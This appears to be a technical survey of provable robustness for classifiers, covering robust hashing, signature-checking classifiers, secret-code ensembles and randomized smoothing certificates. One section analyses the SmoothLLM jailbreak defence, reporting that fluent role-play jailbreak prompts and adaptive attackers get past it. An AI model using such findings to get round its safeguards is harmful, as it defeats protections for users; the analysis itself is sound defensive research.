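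Some systems reduce each image to a short list of numbers, so that similar images should get nearby lists. One such system, Apple's NeuralHash from 2021, was meant to match pictures on a phone against a database. An attacker might slightly alter a picture in the database so that its list moves far from the original, or construct an innocent picture whose list is close to the list of a picture in the database.

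A robust distance-preserving hash would prevent both attacks. Its key is public and its output has fewer bits than its input. No efficient attacker who knows the key can find two inputs whose distance the hash multiplies by more than a factor s, or by less than a factor t. The ratio s/t is called the distortion and should ideally be close to 1.

The assumption needed depends on how distance is measured. In the lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan states that collision-resistant hash functions are enough for Hamming distance. These standard cryptographic tools are compressing functions for which no efficient attacker can find two inputs with the same output. Vaikuntanathan also states that standard assumptions, even those about lattices, are not enough for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

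*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new assumption for this case. The paper's hash multiplies an input of n numbers by a random m × n matrix A, with m < n, then divides by √m and rounds the result. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that, before rounding, this approximately preserves distances between points chosen without looking at A.

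An attacker who sees A can do better by solving linear equations to find a nonzero z with Az = 0. Adding z to an input leaves its hash unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore restrict inputs to whole numbers from 0 to B, such as pixel values up to 255. The difference between two inputs then consists of whole numbers from −B to B, but solutions to the equations are usually fractions.

The attacker's remaining task is to find a nonzero x made of such whole numbers with

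‖Ax‖ < κ√m ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A smaller κ means that the hash shrinks the distance more. Ignoring constants, solutions exist down to κ ≈ (2B + 1)^(−n/m), but the best known efficient algorithms only reach about κ ≈ (1/B)√(m/n). With B = 1 and n = 16m, some differences shrink by a factor of about 43 million, while the known algorithms find only those that shrink by a factor of about four.

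When B = 1, one of these algorithms just goes through the columns of A and adds or subtracts each one, whichever keeps the running total shorter. The new assumption is that no efficient algorithm does much better.

Bogdanov and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is hard. First, they prove that the arrangement of the solutions prevents a class of algorithms that process the columns one at a time from solving it, provided the algorithm commits in advance to the approximate length of its answer. Second, they derive hardness from worst-case lattice problems, but only for κ below roughly 1/(B√n), where the attacker's task is harder.

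That second range is too small for the hash. The hash's distortion is (8/κ)√(n/m). Ignoring constants, this is about Bn/m under the new assumption, but at best Bn/√m under the lattice proof. Two different inputs are always between 1 and B√n apart, so a distortion above B√n guarantees nothing. Bn/√m exceeds that limit whenever m is less than n. This fits the statement in Vaikuntanathan's slides, but it shows only that the known lattice proof is too weak. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether the proof can be strengthened.

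The new assumption does well on two of the criteria. Its instances are random matrices, and anyone can check a claimed solution with one multiplication. It is less independent, because whenever the hash shrinks the distance between two inputs too much, their difference is a solution, so the assumption nearly restates the hash's security. Researchers have studied closely related problems since at least 2019, but the assumption dates only from 2025. In his slides, Vaikuntanathan invites people to break it. He also reports that a dishonest party can generate a nearly random matrix together with a hidden solution, so users need evidence that the matrix was drawn honestly.

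The present construction is too coarse for ordinary image classifiers. The usual budget allows each of an image's n pixel values to change by up to 8, which can move the image a Euclidean distance of 8√n. Any two images are at most 255√n apart, only about 32 times as far. The hash would therefore need a distortion below 32 to separate altered copies from unrelated images, but with pixel values up to 255 its distortion is at least on the order of 255.

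Bogdanov and colleagues suggest first applying a map that turns similarity in meaning into Euclidean distance, then compressing its output with the hash. They don't construct this map, which would itself have to resist attackers. The cryptography would therefore protect the compression but wouldn't prove that the recognition of similar images is secure.

### Assumptions about how attacks behave

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the language model on every copy and takes a majority vote. Its certificate covers attackers who append a string to a harmful request, and assumes that this string is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k characters of the string change.

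This assumption describes the properties of attack strings, whereas a hardness assumption describes what efficient algorithms can't do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with two known attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but they didn't stop working. For one combination of attack, model and type of change, the fitted success rate fell to about 4% after six changes and levelled off at 1.3%.

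Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them the attacker's, and the defence changes 24 at random in each copy of the prompt. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, at least six changes fall in the attacker's string about 98% of the time, so each copy resists the jailbreak with a probability of at least about 93%. The attacker wins a vote among ten copies less than one time in 10,000.

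That last figure requires ε to hold for each attack string separately, but the measured success rate is an average over many prompts. If 5% of strings survived every change and the rest never did, the average would still be 5%. Voting wouldn't stop the surviving strings, however many copies the defence made, so the attacker would win 5% of the time. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for those strings, but the certificate's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the altered copies.

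The original assumption also fails on the fluent public prompts that Pratap and colleagues used, because changing a tenth of the characters in a long role-playing scenario doesn't remove its meaning. Across their six models, the prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time without SmoothLLM and 15.17% with it. With 600 conversations in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but the defence clearly didn't provide the protection guaranteed by its certificate for k-unstable strings. On one model the success rate rose from 24% to 38%, but this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, so chance may have exaggerated it.

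The instability assumption is easy to falsify, and these experiments falsified it for the attacks tested. It fails the other two criteria because it isn't independent of the scheme, since it concerns how attacks behave under the defence's own random changes, and because the attacker chooses the instance rather than the challenger. Goldreich's objection applies directly, since a designer can't justify an assumption about which strings an attacker will choose. Shi and colleagues' assumption about random binary classifiers also concerns how attacks behave, but there the defender at least draws the classifiers at random.

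For a classifier, a certificate of this kind can still be useful against a fixed set of known attacks, such as those in a widely shared tool. Its ε would have to come from measurements on the deployed model, repeated whenever the model or the attacks changed.

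## Two security proofs, step by step

Garg and colleagues derive a classifier's robustness from the security of the digital signatures they attach to its inputs. Shi and colleagues instead hide random choices inside the classifier and leave its inputs unchanged. They prove that an attack on the whole classifier would yield an attack on one small component, and assume that no such attack exists.

### A classifier that checks signatures

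Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and any classifier h for it, however easy h is to fool. From these they build a new task. A program draws each of its inputs as follows:

1. It draws a labelled example (x, y) from the original task.
2. It generates a new key pair and signs x with the secret key, which gives a signature σ.
3. It encodes the public key with an error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundancy to a message, so that a decoder can recover the message after some bits have flipped. The simplest one repeats every bit three times and takes a majority vote.
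4. It outputs x, σ and the encoded public key as a single input with label y. The secret key is not part of the output.

The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature on x. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs h(x), and otherwise it abstains.

Using one key pair for the whole task would be simpler but would cause two problems. First, the designer would have to give the learner the public key in addition to the examples, and a designer who is allowed to pass on extra information could pass on a finished robust classifier. Second, only someone with the secret key could draw new examples, so outsiders couldn't run the security game.

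Using new keys for every input solves both problems, but an attacker could then generate its own key pair, sign an altered picture, and replace the original public key with its own. The error-correcting code prevents this because the decoder recovers the original key unless the attacker flips many bits.

### Turning an attacker into a forger

The proof uses a restricted version of the forgery game in which the forger may request only one signature. Suppose an efficient attacker A beats the new classifier. A forger can use A like this:

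1. The forger receives a public key from its challenger.
2. It draws (x, y) from the original task and asks the challenger to sign x.
3. It encodes the public key and gives A the complete input together with y. A can't tell this from a real challenge, because the forger has drawn the input in exactly the same way.
4. It answers A's queries by running the classifier itself. If A asks for more examples, it makes them with key pairs of its own.
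5. A returns an altered input, and the forger outputs the picture x′ and signature σ′ that it contains.

If A wins, it has stayed within the budget, so the altered key string still decodes to the original public key. The classifier has not abstained, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under that key. If x′ is the same as x, then h was already wrong about x, which happens with probability α, the ordinary error of h. If x′ differs from x, the forger holds a valid signature on a message that its challenger never signed. Therefore

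Pr[A wins] ≤ α + Pr[the forger succeeds]

The last term is negligible if the signature scheme is secure. The new classifier's ordinary error is also α, because an honest signature always verifies. Efficient attackers therefore gain only a negligible advantage over the baseline, as the definition of computational robustness requires.

Step 4 assumes that the forger can efficiently run h and draw examples from the original task. If it can't, the signature scheme has to remain secure against forgers that get h and the examples from an oracle.

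### The gap between efficient and unlimited attackers

Suppose the original inputs are 784-pixel black-and-white pictures, with one bit per pixel, and that changing 20 pixels is enough to fool h. A signature has 512 bits. The encoded public key has 10,000 bits, and the decoder can correct any 1,000 flips. Each new input is then 11,296 bits long.

An attacker with unlimited time changes the 20 pixels, tries every possible signature until one verifies, and replaces the old signature with it. This takes at most 20 + 512 = 532 flips, and usually about 276, because about half the bits of the new signature match the old one. An efficient attacker can't do noticeably better than the baseline even with 1,000 flips. So for any budget from 532 to 1,000 flips, adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

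In general, an unlimited attacker needs as many flips as it takes to fool h, plus at most the length of the signature, while efficient attackers fail even with a number of flips proportional to the length of the code. To make this gap as wide as possible, Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of a logarithm. Such short signatures require a stronger assumption than usual, that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

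The budget of 1,000 is less impressive than it looks. It exceeds the number of pixels, so the attacker may replace the entire picture, and it is this large only because 10,000 of the 11,296 bits are an encoded key.

The guarantee also disappears above a certain budget, because the classifier accepts any public key. Two unrelated encoded keys typically differ in about 5,000 bits, and an attacker who flips about 4,000 of those can make the decoder recover their own key. With about 4,300 flips in total, the attacker can get an altered picture accepted without any difficult computation. If the classifier instead stored a trusted camera's public key, this attack wouldn't work at any budget.

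The classifier contains no secret, so the proof also covers attackers with white-box access. In step 3 the forger could give A the classifier's complete code without changing the rest of the argument. Only the secret key for the challenge input has to stay hidden.

The result so far concerns only one classifier, and another classifier for the same task might resist even unlimited attackers. Garg and colleagues strengthen the result by starting from a task that no efficient learner can learn robustly, of the kind cryptographers build from pseudorandom functions. Unlimited attackers then almost always beat whatever an efficient learner produces, although a classifier that resists efficient attackers exists. They can't start from a task with no robust classifier at all, because if small changes never alter the true label, the true labelling rule is itself a robust classifier.

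### The version without abstention

Garg and colleagues also construct a task for classifiers that must always give a label. The labels 0 and 1 are equally common. Each input contains an encoded message x, an encoded public key, and many copies of one string. If the label is 1, the string is a valid signature on x. If the label is 0, it is a random string of the same length that doesn't verify. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy verifies, and 0 otherwise.

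With the same code and signature length as before, an input has 10,000 copies of the string and more than 5 million bits. An attacker who can flip at most 1,000 bits can't turn a 1 into a 0, because the key and the message still decode correctly after that many flips, and damaging all 10,000 copies would take at least 10,000 flips. If x were not encoded, a single flip in x would invalidate all the copies. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find one and insert it with at most 512 flips, but an efficient attacker can't forge one.

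The classifier makes no errors on ordinary inputs, and efficient attackers with 1,000 flips win with only negligible probability. Attackers with unlimited computing power win every game in which the label is 0, which is half of all games, so the classifier does no better against them than a coin toss. This version can't be wrapped around an existing classifier, and its answer depends only on whether a signature verifies.

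### Integrity is not tolerance

The wrapper corrects flips in the encoded key, but it abstains after almost any change to the picture or the signature, however harmless. Suppose a poor connection flips each bit with a probability of 0.1%. On average, that alters less than one pixel per picture, which h would probably tolerate. But all 1,296 bits of the picture and signature arrive intact only 27% of the time, so the wrapper abstains 73% of the time. It will also nearly always abstain after ordinary lossy compression of the picture.

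The theorem therefore guarantees integrity, meaning that the classifier labels only pictures that haven't changed since they were signed. People who ask for a robust classifier usually want tolerance instead, so that a slightly altered picture of a cat still gets the label "cat".

Garg and colleagues' definition permits this because it counts abstention on an altered input in the defender's favour, no matter who altered the input or why. The ordinary error rate doesn't reveal the problem either, since it covers only unaltered inputs. A definition could exclude the wrapper with a clause about honest changes. Let T be a stated random process, such as transmission noise or standard compression, and require that

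Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y] ≤ R′

where h is now the complete classifier and abstention counts as an error. In the noise example, the wrapper satisfies this only if R′ is at least 73%. A stricter clause would let the attacker win whenever the classifier abstains within the budget. The wrapper would then lose every game, because the attacker only has to flip one pixel.

Neither clause excludes the version without abstention, which still gives the right label under the same noise because thousands of copies of the signature survive intact. To exclude it, a definition has to fix the data distribution in advance, so that the designer must defend a given task rather than invent one. The designer could then rely on signatures only where the people who supply the data actually sign it.

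A designer could also try to make the wrapper tolerant by encoding the picture and the signature with an error-correcting code. If that code corrected every change within the budget, no attacker could alter what the classifier reads, even with unlimited time, and the signature would be unnecessary. The code would still not correct a change made before encoding, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

Garg and colleagues claim only that for some tasks, limiting the attacker's computation makes a classifier more robust. They anticipate the objection that their task is ad hoc, and reply that before their work there was no provable evidence that computational hardness could help. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but they leave open whether hardness can also help in natural tasks such as image classification.

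They are hopeful about natural tasks because there are exponentially many ways to alter a long input, which may leave a wide gap between what efficient and unlimited searches can find. This is weak evidence, because there are also exponentially many ways to alter a photograph, and attackers who follow the gradient still find adversarial examples quickly.

### An ensemble with secret codes

Shi and colleagues split a task with N classes into many yes-or-no questions. The defender proceeds as follows:

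1. It fills a table of N rows and M columns with random plus and minus signs, and keeps the table secret. Each class has one row, which serves as its code.
2. For each column, it trains a component on the public data to separate the classes marked plus from those marked minus. With ten classes, one component might learn to tell cats, frogs, ships and trucks from everything else.
3. To label an input, it runs all M components, which gives a string of M signs, and finds the row closest to that string. If they differ in fewer than rM places, it answers with that row's class. Otherwise it abstains.

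The threshold r is below one third. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri used codes of this kind in the 1990s to correct the mistakes of individual components. Shi and colleagues make the codes random and hide them.

With M = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the classifier answers "cat" only if at most 49 components disagree with the cat row. The rows for "cat" and "dog" differ in about 500 places. To make the classifier answer "dog" for a cat, an attacker must therefore reverse nearly all of those 500 components and leave most of the others alone, without knowing which components differ.

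In the security game, the attacker knows the training data, the training procedure, M and r, but not the table. It submits Q queries, all chosen in advance, and sees only the final answers. Then it submits an altered version of a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and it wins if the classifier gives the altered version a different label. If the classifier abstains, the defender wins. Because the classifier labels the original picture correctly, the baseline is zero, not the ordinary error rate.

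### The assumption about one component

The proof rests on an assumption about a single component that the attacker can't query. Suppose the attacker wants to turn a picture of class y into class t. The component's column is random, except that y and t have opposite signs, which the attacker knows. The attacker picks one change to the picture and succeeds if it reverses the component's answer. Let d be the share of random columns on which the best possible change fails.

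Shi and colleagues assume that, as the number of classes N grows, d shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/N. In practice, they hope that d stays above some constant. This sounds modest, since it would allow a change that fools 70% of components.

The assumption covers every change within the budget, including changes that no efficient attacker could find, so it is a statistical assumption rather than a hardness assumption. If it is true, the attacker's computing time doesn't matter, and the defence relies only on what the attacker doesn't know. It also requires that no change within the budget turns the picture into a genuine picture of class t, because such a change would reverse nearly every component.

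The asymptotic form is of little use to a designer, because the task fixes N, the number of classes. The designer can raise M, though, so the concrete bound is more informative.

### From the component to the ensemble

The reduction starts with one unknown component and an attacker that beats ensembles. The solver trains M − 1 more components with its own random columns, then runs the attacker, answering its queries using only those components. If the unknown component's vote would not have changed any answer, the attacker behaves as it would against the full ensemble. The attacker's output is then also an attack on the unknown component.

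To see how good that attack must be, consider one column of the table and a target class t. With probability ½, y and t have the same sign in this column, and the attacker needs the component's answer to stay as it is. At best, it always does. With probability ½ the signs differ, and the attacker has to reverse the answer, which fails with probability at least d. So the component disagrees with the row for t with probability at least d/2, and on average at least Md/2 components disagree with it. The attacker wins only if fewer than rM do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, gives

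Pr[the attacker reaches class t] ≤ exp(−2M(d/2 − r)²)

when r is less than d/2. For M = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the bound depends heavily on d:

| Failure rate d on one component | Expected disagreements (49 allowed) | Bound for one target class | Bound for any of nine target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | at least 150 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2 | at least 100 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | at least 50 | None | None |

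The last column multiplies the bound by nine because the attacker wins by reaching any of the nine wrong classes. Shi and colleagues include this factor in an intermediate step but omit it from their final bound. This matters little, since a slightly larger M compensates for the missing factor.

Their theorem states the same relationship in reverse. An attacker that beats the ensemble with probability ε yields a change whose failure rate on one component is below

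2(r + √(ln(1/ε)/2M))

An attacker that wins 1% of the time against the example ensemble therefore yields a change that fails on fewer than 20% of components. The theorem turns a weak guarantee for each component into a strong guarantee for the ensemble, much as a vote among many mediocre judges can be reliable if their errors are independent.

A smaller r strengthens the bound but makes the classifier abstain more often. If each component has a 5% chance of disagreeing with the correct row on a blurry picture, the example ensemble answers only about half the time.

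### A gap in the argument about queries

The bound above assumes that the attacker has learned nothing about the table, so Shi and colleagues must show that the answers to its queries reveal nothing about any single column. They argue that one component can affect an answer only if the others leave the result exactly on the edge between answering and abstaining. According to their formula, the chance that any of a billion queries to the example ensemble lands on that edge is less than one in a trillion.

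That calculation treats the components' answers as random signs unrelated to the rows of the table, but the defender trained the components to reproduce those rows. If the answers were unrelated, they would differ from every row in about 500 places, and the classifier would abstain on almost every photograph, including ordinary ones.

If each component has a 5% chance of disagreeing with the cat row on a blurry picture, the true probability that a particular component decides the outcome is about 6%. An attacker can choose such pictures. This doesn't show that the answers reveal enough for an attack, but the published proof doesn't rule that out. Without queries, the bound in the table still holds if the assumption about d is true.

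Even a repaired proof of this kind would cover only one round of queries fixed in advance. It would not cover white-box access, because anyone who sees the table knows which components to reverse.

### How secret the codes are

Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker can't try every code because the number of codes grows exponentially with the number of classes. With ten classes, however, a column has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, and just 256 of these give y a plus and t a minus. The training data and procedure are public, so an attacker could train a component for each of the 256 columns and look for one change that works on most of them. Under the assumption, no such change exists, and the secret table doesn't make searching for one any harder.

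Raising M doesn't help with this. If M is far above 1,024, the table contains every possible column in nearly equal numbers, so an attacker can largely guess its contents. The ensemble's security then depends almost entirely on d being large, even against an attacker who has never sent a query.

### The experiments

Shi and colleagues measured how effective known attacks are against individual components. They trained 30 components with random columns, attacked an ordinary ten-class classifier, and checked how often the resulting changes also reversed the components' answers.

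On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the test used a simple one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The attack was most successful at turning a 1 into a 7, but even then it reversed only 14% of components on average. That 86% failure rate would be more than enough for the bound.

They also tried a budget of 1, to illustrate how robust their assumption is. With that budget, an attacker can replace the digit 1 with a genuine 7. The assumption is therefore false at that budget whatever the experiment finds, because it is about the best change that exists and the experiment measures only how one attack performs.

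On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues used a stronger attack with the usual budget of 8. They report that the assumption held for most pairs of classes but failed when the attack turned cats, deer and dogs into frogs. They call this failure interpretable, because people also find these classes similar. The similarity may explain the failure, but it doesn't protect the classifier, since an attacker who wants any wrong label can choose "frog".

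About 15 of the 30 components were relevant to any one picture and target class. If the true failure rate is 0.2, an estimate from 15 components has a standard error of about 0.1. An experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish d = 0.1, where the bound guarantees nothing, from d = 0.3, where the bound is about two in a billion.

Finally, Shi and colleagues attacked the complete ensemble with a substitute model trained over several rounds of queries. This test goes beyond what the theorem covers. They report good accuracy under attack when r is small, counting abstention as a success, and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. But the substitute was a small two-layer network and the attack on it was the one-step method. Both came from a standard software library, and they had not adapted the attack to random codes.

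### Later tests of related ensembles

Verma and Swami proposed a similar ensemble, also in 2019, which assigns codes to classes but doesn't rely on keeping them secret. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to less than 5% with white-box access. Shi and colleagues never claimed security against white-box attackers, so the result doesn't contradict their theorem. But it shows that training components on different splits of the classes doesn't by itself prevent one small change from fooling most of them.

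Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested the same ensemble against attackers who could query it and train a substitute model on its outputs. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did worse than an undefended network, except against an attacker with only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, its accuracy under attack was on average 6.82 percentage points higher than the undefended network's.

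Some of their other results are more encouraging for Shi and colleagues' design. Of nine defences, the two that did best on CIFAR-10 could both reject suspicious inputs. One of them, Buffer Zones, gives each of several classifiers its own secret transformation of the input and abstains unless they all agree. Its strongest version improved accuracy under one attack by 66.7 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that abstention helps because the attacker can't use a rejected input to train its substitute. Shi and colleagues' ensemble also combines secrets with abstention, whereas Verma and Swami's always gives a label.

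*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that such ensembles resist adaptive attacks better when the components are independent and the rows of the table are far apart. Shi and colleagues' design has both properties, because they train every component separately and long random rows are far apart with high probability. But these evaluations measure how often attacks on particular ensembles succeed. Neither Tramèr's nor Mahmood's team measured the value of d for the best change against all 256 relevant columns, which the bound requires.

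## Why no practical classifier has such a guarantee

Certified robustness provides only part of the missing proofs. A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated distance alters a classifier's answer on a given input, even if the attacker has unlimited computing time. But the distances are short, and even good classifiers get no certificate for many inputs.

### How a certificate works

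Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds fresh random noise to every number in each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p_A of the noisy copies and gives the runner-up label on a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g answers "cat" on every input within Euclidean distance R of x, where

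R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could use that distance to change one number by 0.64 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the attacker spread it evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each would change by only about 0.4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

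The proof is short when there are only two labels. Moving x by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The worst case, among classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. It labels a point in the moved cloud "cat" with probability Φ(1.28 − s/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This probability is 61% at s = 0.5 and falls to 50% at s = 0.64. It is at least as high for every other classifier in the group, so "cat" keeps its majority up to that distance. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

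The argument requires no assumptions about f or how the attacker searches, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The program has to estimate it from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can choose.

Another kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Suppose the sign of a score f(x) decides between two labels, and moving the input by a distance s never changes the score by more than K·s. Then the label stays the same for any move shorter than |f(x)|/K. This takes one run of the network and no sampling, but K has to be small for the guarantee to cover a useful distance. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024, even if the network as a whole never stretches distances nearly that much.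 *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from layers that never increase distances, so K stays at 1.

### Current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under the best known attack. As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network was still first. The leaderboard also includes a 2020 network with a robustness proof. The table compares these two networks with Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

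| Data | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 on each number | 93.68% | 73.71% | Known attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 on each number | 44.73% | 32.24% | Proof |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 67% | 49% | Proof, with a small chance of error |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | 57% | 37% | Proof, with a small chance of error |
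| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 3 | 44% | 12% | Proof, with a small chance of error |

The proof for the 2020 network is nearly tight, since known attacks reduce its accuracy only to 32.64%. Training the network to be easy to certify lowers its accuracy so much that it misclassifies more than half of ordinary pictures.

More recent work has improved on the older certificates. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters, compared with at most 32 million in most earlier networks of this type. On ImageNet at distance 1, the larger networks certify up to 8 percentage points more pictures than the earlier ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10, with the budget measured by the sum of all changes. Its certified accuracy is 84.3% at a budget of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3, while the best earlier method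 in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. Such a small decline would be remarkable, but the method uses a linear approximation of the network around each input, and a proof about the approximation covers the network only if it also bounds the approximation error.

Distances in the table are hard to compare directly. Researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers with changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value, as Reznik and colleagues did. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 6, so a certificate for distance 1 covers only a small part of the changes usually tested.

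### What a certificate guarantees in the security game

Certified accuracy gives an upper bound on adversarial risk. If a classifier correctly labels 37% of ImageNet pictures with a certificate for distance 1, no attacker within that distance wins more than 63% of games. If its ordinary error is 43%, the attacker's advantage is at most 20 percentage points. This bound requires no hardness assumption and holds for any attack strategy and any amount of computation, which is more than a cryptographic proof usually offers. But a cryptographer would expect a negligible advantage, which is far less than 20 points.

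Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a single certificate doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that gives everything the same label gets a certificate for every input. An altered picture with the wrong label can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that small changes won't restore the right label. They conclude that certificates may be security theatre, especially when users take them as a reason to drop other precautions.

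That conclusion is too strong for an attacker who stays within the budget. Suppose the attacker can change a picture by at most distance b, and the classifier's label for the changed picture is certified for distance b. The original picture lies within that distance, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error. Cullen and colleagues' warning does apply to attackers who exceed the certified distance, and to changes that Euclidean distance measures badly, such as rotations. They also note that certificates help attackers by showing where not to look for adversarial examples.

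### What theory proves for simple classifiers

A halfspace is a classifier with one flat boundary and a different label on each side. Suppose each input consists of d numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the boundary passes through the centre, about 8% of inputs lie within distance 0.1 of it. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.1 can't change the classifier's answer on the other 92%.

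The standard algorithm for learning halfspaces from imperfect labels loses this property because it returns a polynomial instead of a halfspace. For example, a polynomial classifier could multiply 100 of the input's numbers together and answer according to the sign of the product. Flipping the sign of any one of them flips the answer, and in about 55% of inputs at least one of them is within 0.01 of zero. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, fix this by training the polynomial so that random noise rarely changes its answer, then correcting the answer at points where noise usually does change it. The resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as the best halfspace, and the share of inputs near enough to its boundary for an attacker to reach it is roughly proportional to how far the attacker can move an input.

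A customer can also verify this robustness without trusting the trainer if randomness gives efficient algorithms no extra power, as most complexity theorists believe. This is consistent with the theorem about undetectable backdoors because the verifier rejects any classifier that lacks the prescribed form.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) extends the result to every kind of classifier for which the share of inputs within distance r of the boundary is at most K·r, for some fixed K. Balls and combinations of a few halfspaces qualify. When r is small, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε², where d is the number of values per input and ε is the extra error the learner tolerates. For d = 784, K = 1 and ε = 10%, that is 784¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹ steps (ignoring constants and logarithms). Lower bounds for a broad family of algorithms suggest that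 no algorithm can do much better in this setting. The theorem also requires bell-curve data, and the paper describes robustness for modern large-scale systems as "far from reach".

A shortage of data is not the main obstacle, at least in theory. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. If some rule in a class of VC dimension v is perfectly robust, the learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples to reach robust error ε with probability 1 − δ. This holds for any set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, as long as the learner knows that set.

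Their learner is much less practical. In its exact form, it trains on every subset of the examples and takes a vote among the resulting rules, so 50 examples would require about 10¹⁵ training runs. Each run must find the rule that an attacker can make misclassify the fewest training examples, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for neural networks in general.

Four premises explain why these results haven't led to a cryptographic guarantee for practical classifiers. Theorems support parts of the last two, but none of the four has been proved for photographs.

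### The task has no exact specification

A designer can't prove that a program meets a goal without stating the goal precisely. *SoK* attributes the difficulty of doing this for images to the lack of an established mathematical framework for human perception. It therefore introduces a "human-like distinguisher", an imagined judge with a person's abilities, but nobody can write this judge as a program. Steinhardt lists other real-world goals that are no easier to formalise, such as a car that doesn't crash or a newsfeed that doesn't spread propaganda.

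Differential privacy shows that machine learning can have a strong guarantee without a specification of the task. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any outcome. This definition compares two runs of the same program, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the talk *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, Szyller (2026) treats differential privacy and cryptography as the gold standard.

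Certified robustness, like differential privacy, compares outputs on two inputs. Differential privacy defines neighbouring datasets exactly, as those that differ in one record. But for pictures, the definition would have to include every pair that a person would label the same, and a distance limit approximates this poorly.

This premise is an observation about perception and language, and it doesn't hold for tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answer. A new design might also avoid the problem by requiring only a narrower property that a program can check, as digital signatures do.

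### No setting raises the cost of attack faster than the cost of use

The AES cipher takes about 40% more work per block with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key (14 rounds instead of 10), but has 2¹²⁸ times as many possible keys. A classifier would need a similar setting, one that makes attacks vastly harder for a modest increase in computation, and there are several candidates.

Running an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as running one. An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient of the networks' combined output, which also takes about M times as much computation per step. The attacker's computation therefore grows at the same rate as the defender's, unless the number of steps also grows with M. Shi and colleagues' bound falls exponentially with M, but only under their unproved assumption about single components and only for attackers who don't know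 the codes.

**Input dimension.** Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces independent noise fourfold, so σ and the certified radius can grow fourfold. But changing 16 times as many pixels by the same amount also makes the Euclidean length of the change four times as large, so the larger radius doesn't cover a larger change per pixel. For inputs with independent parts, greater length helps the attacker, since Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack changes only about √n of n parts, a fraction that shrinks as n grows.

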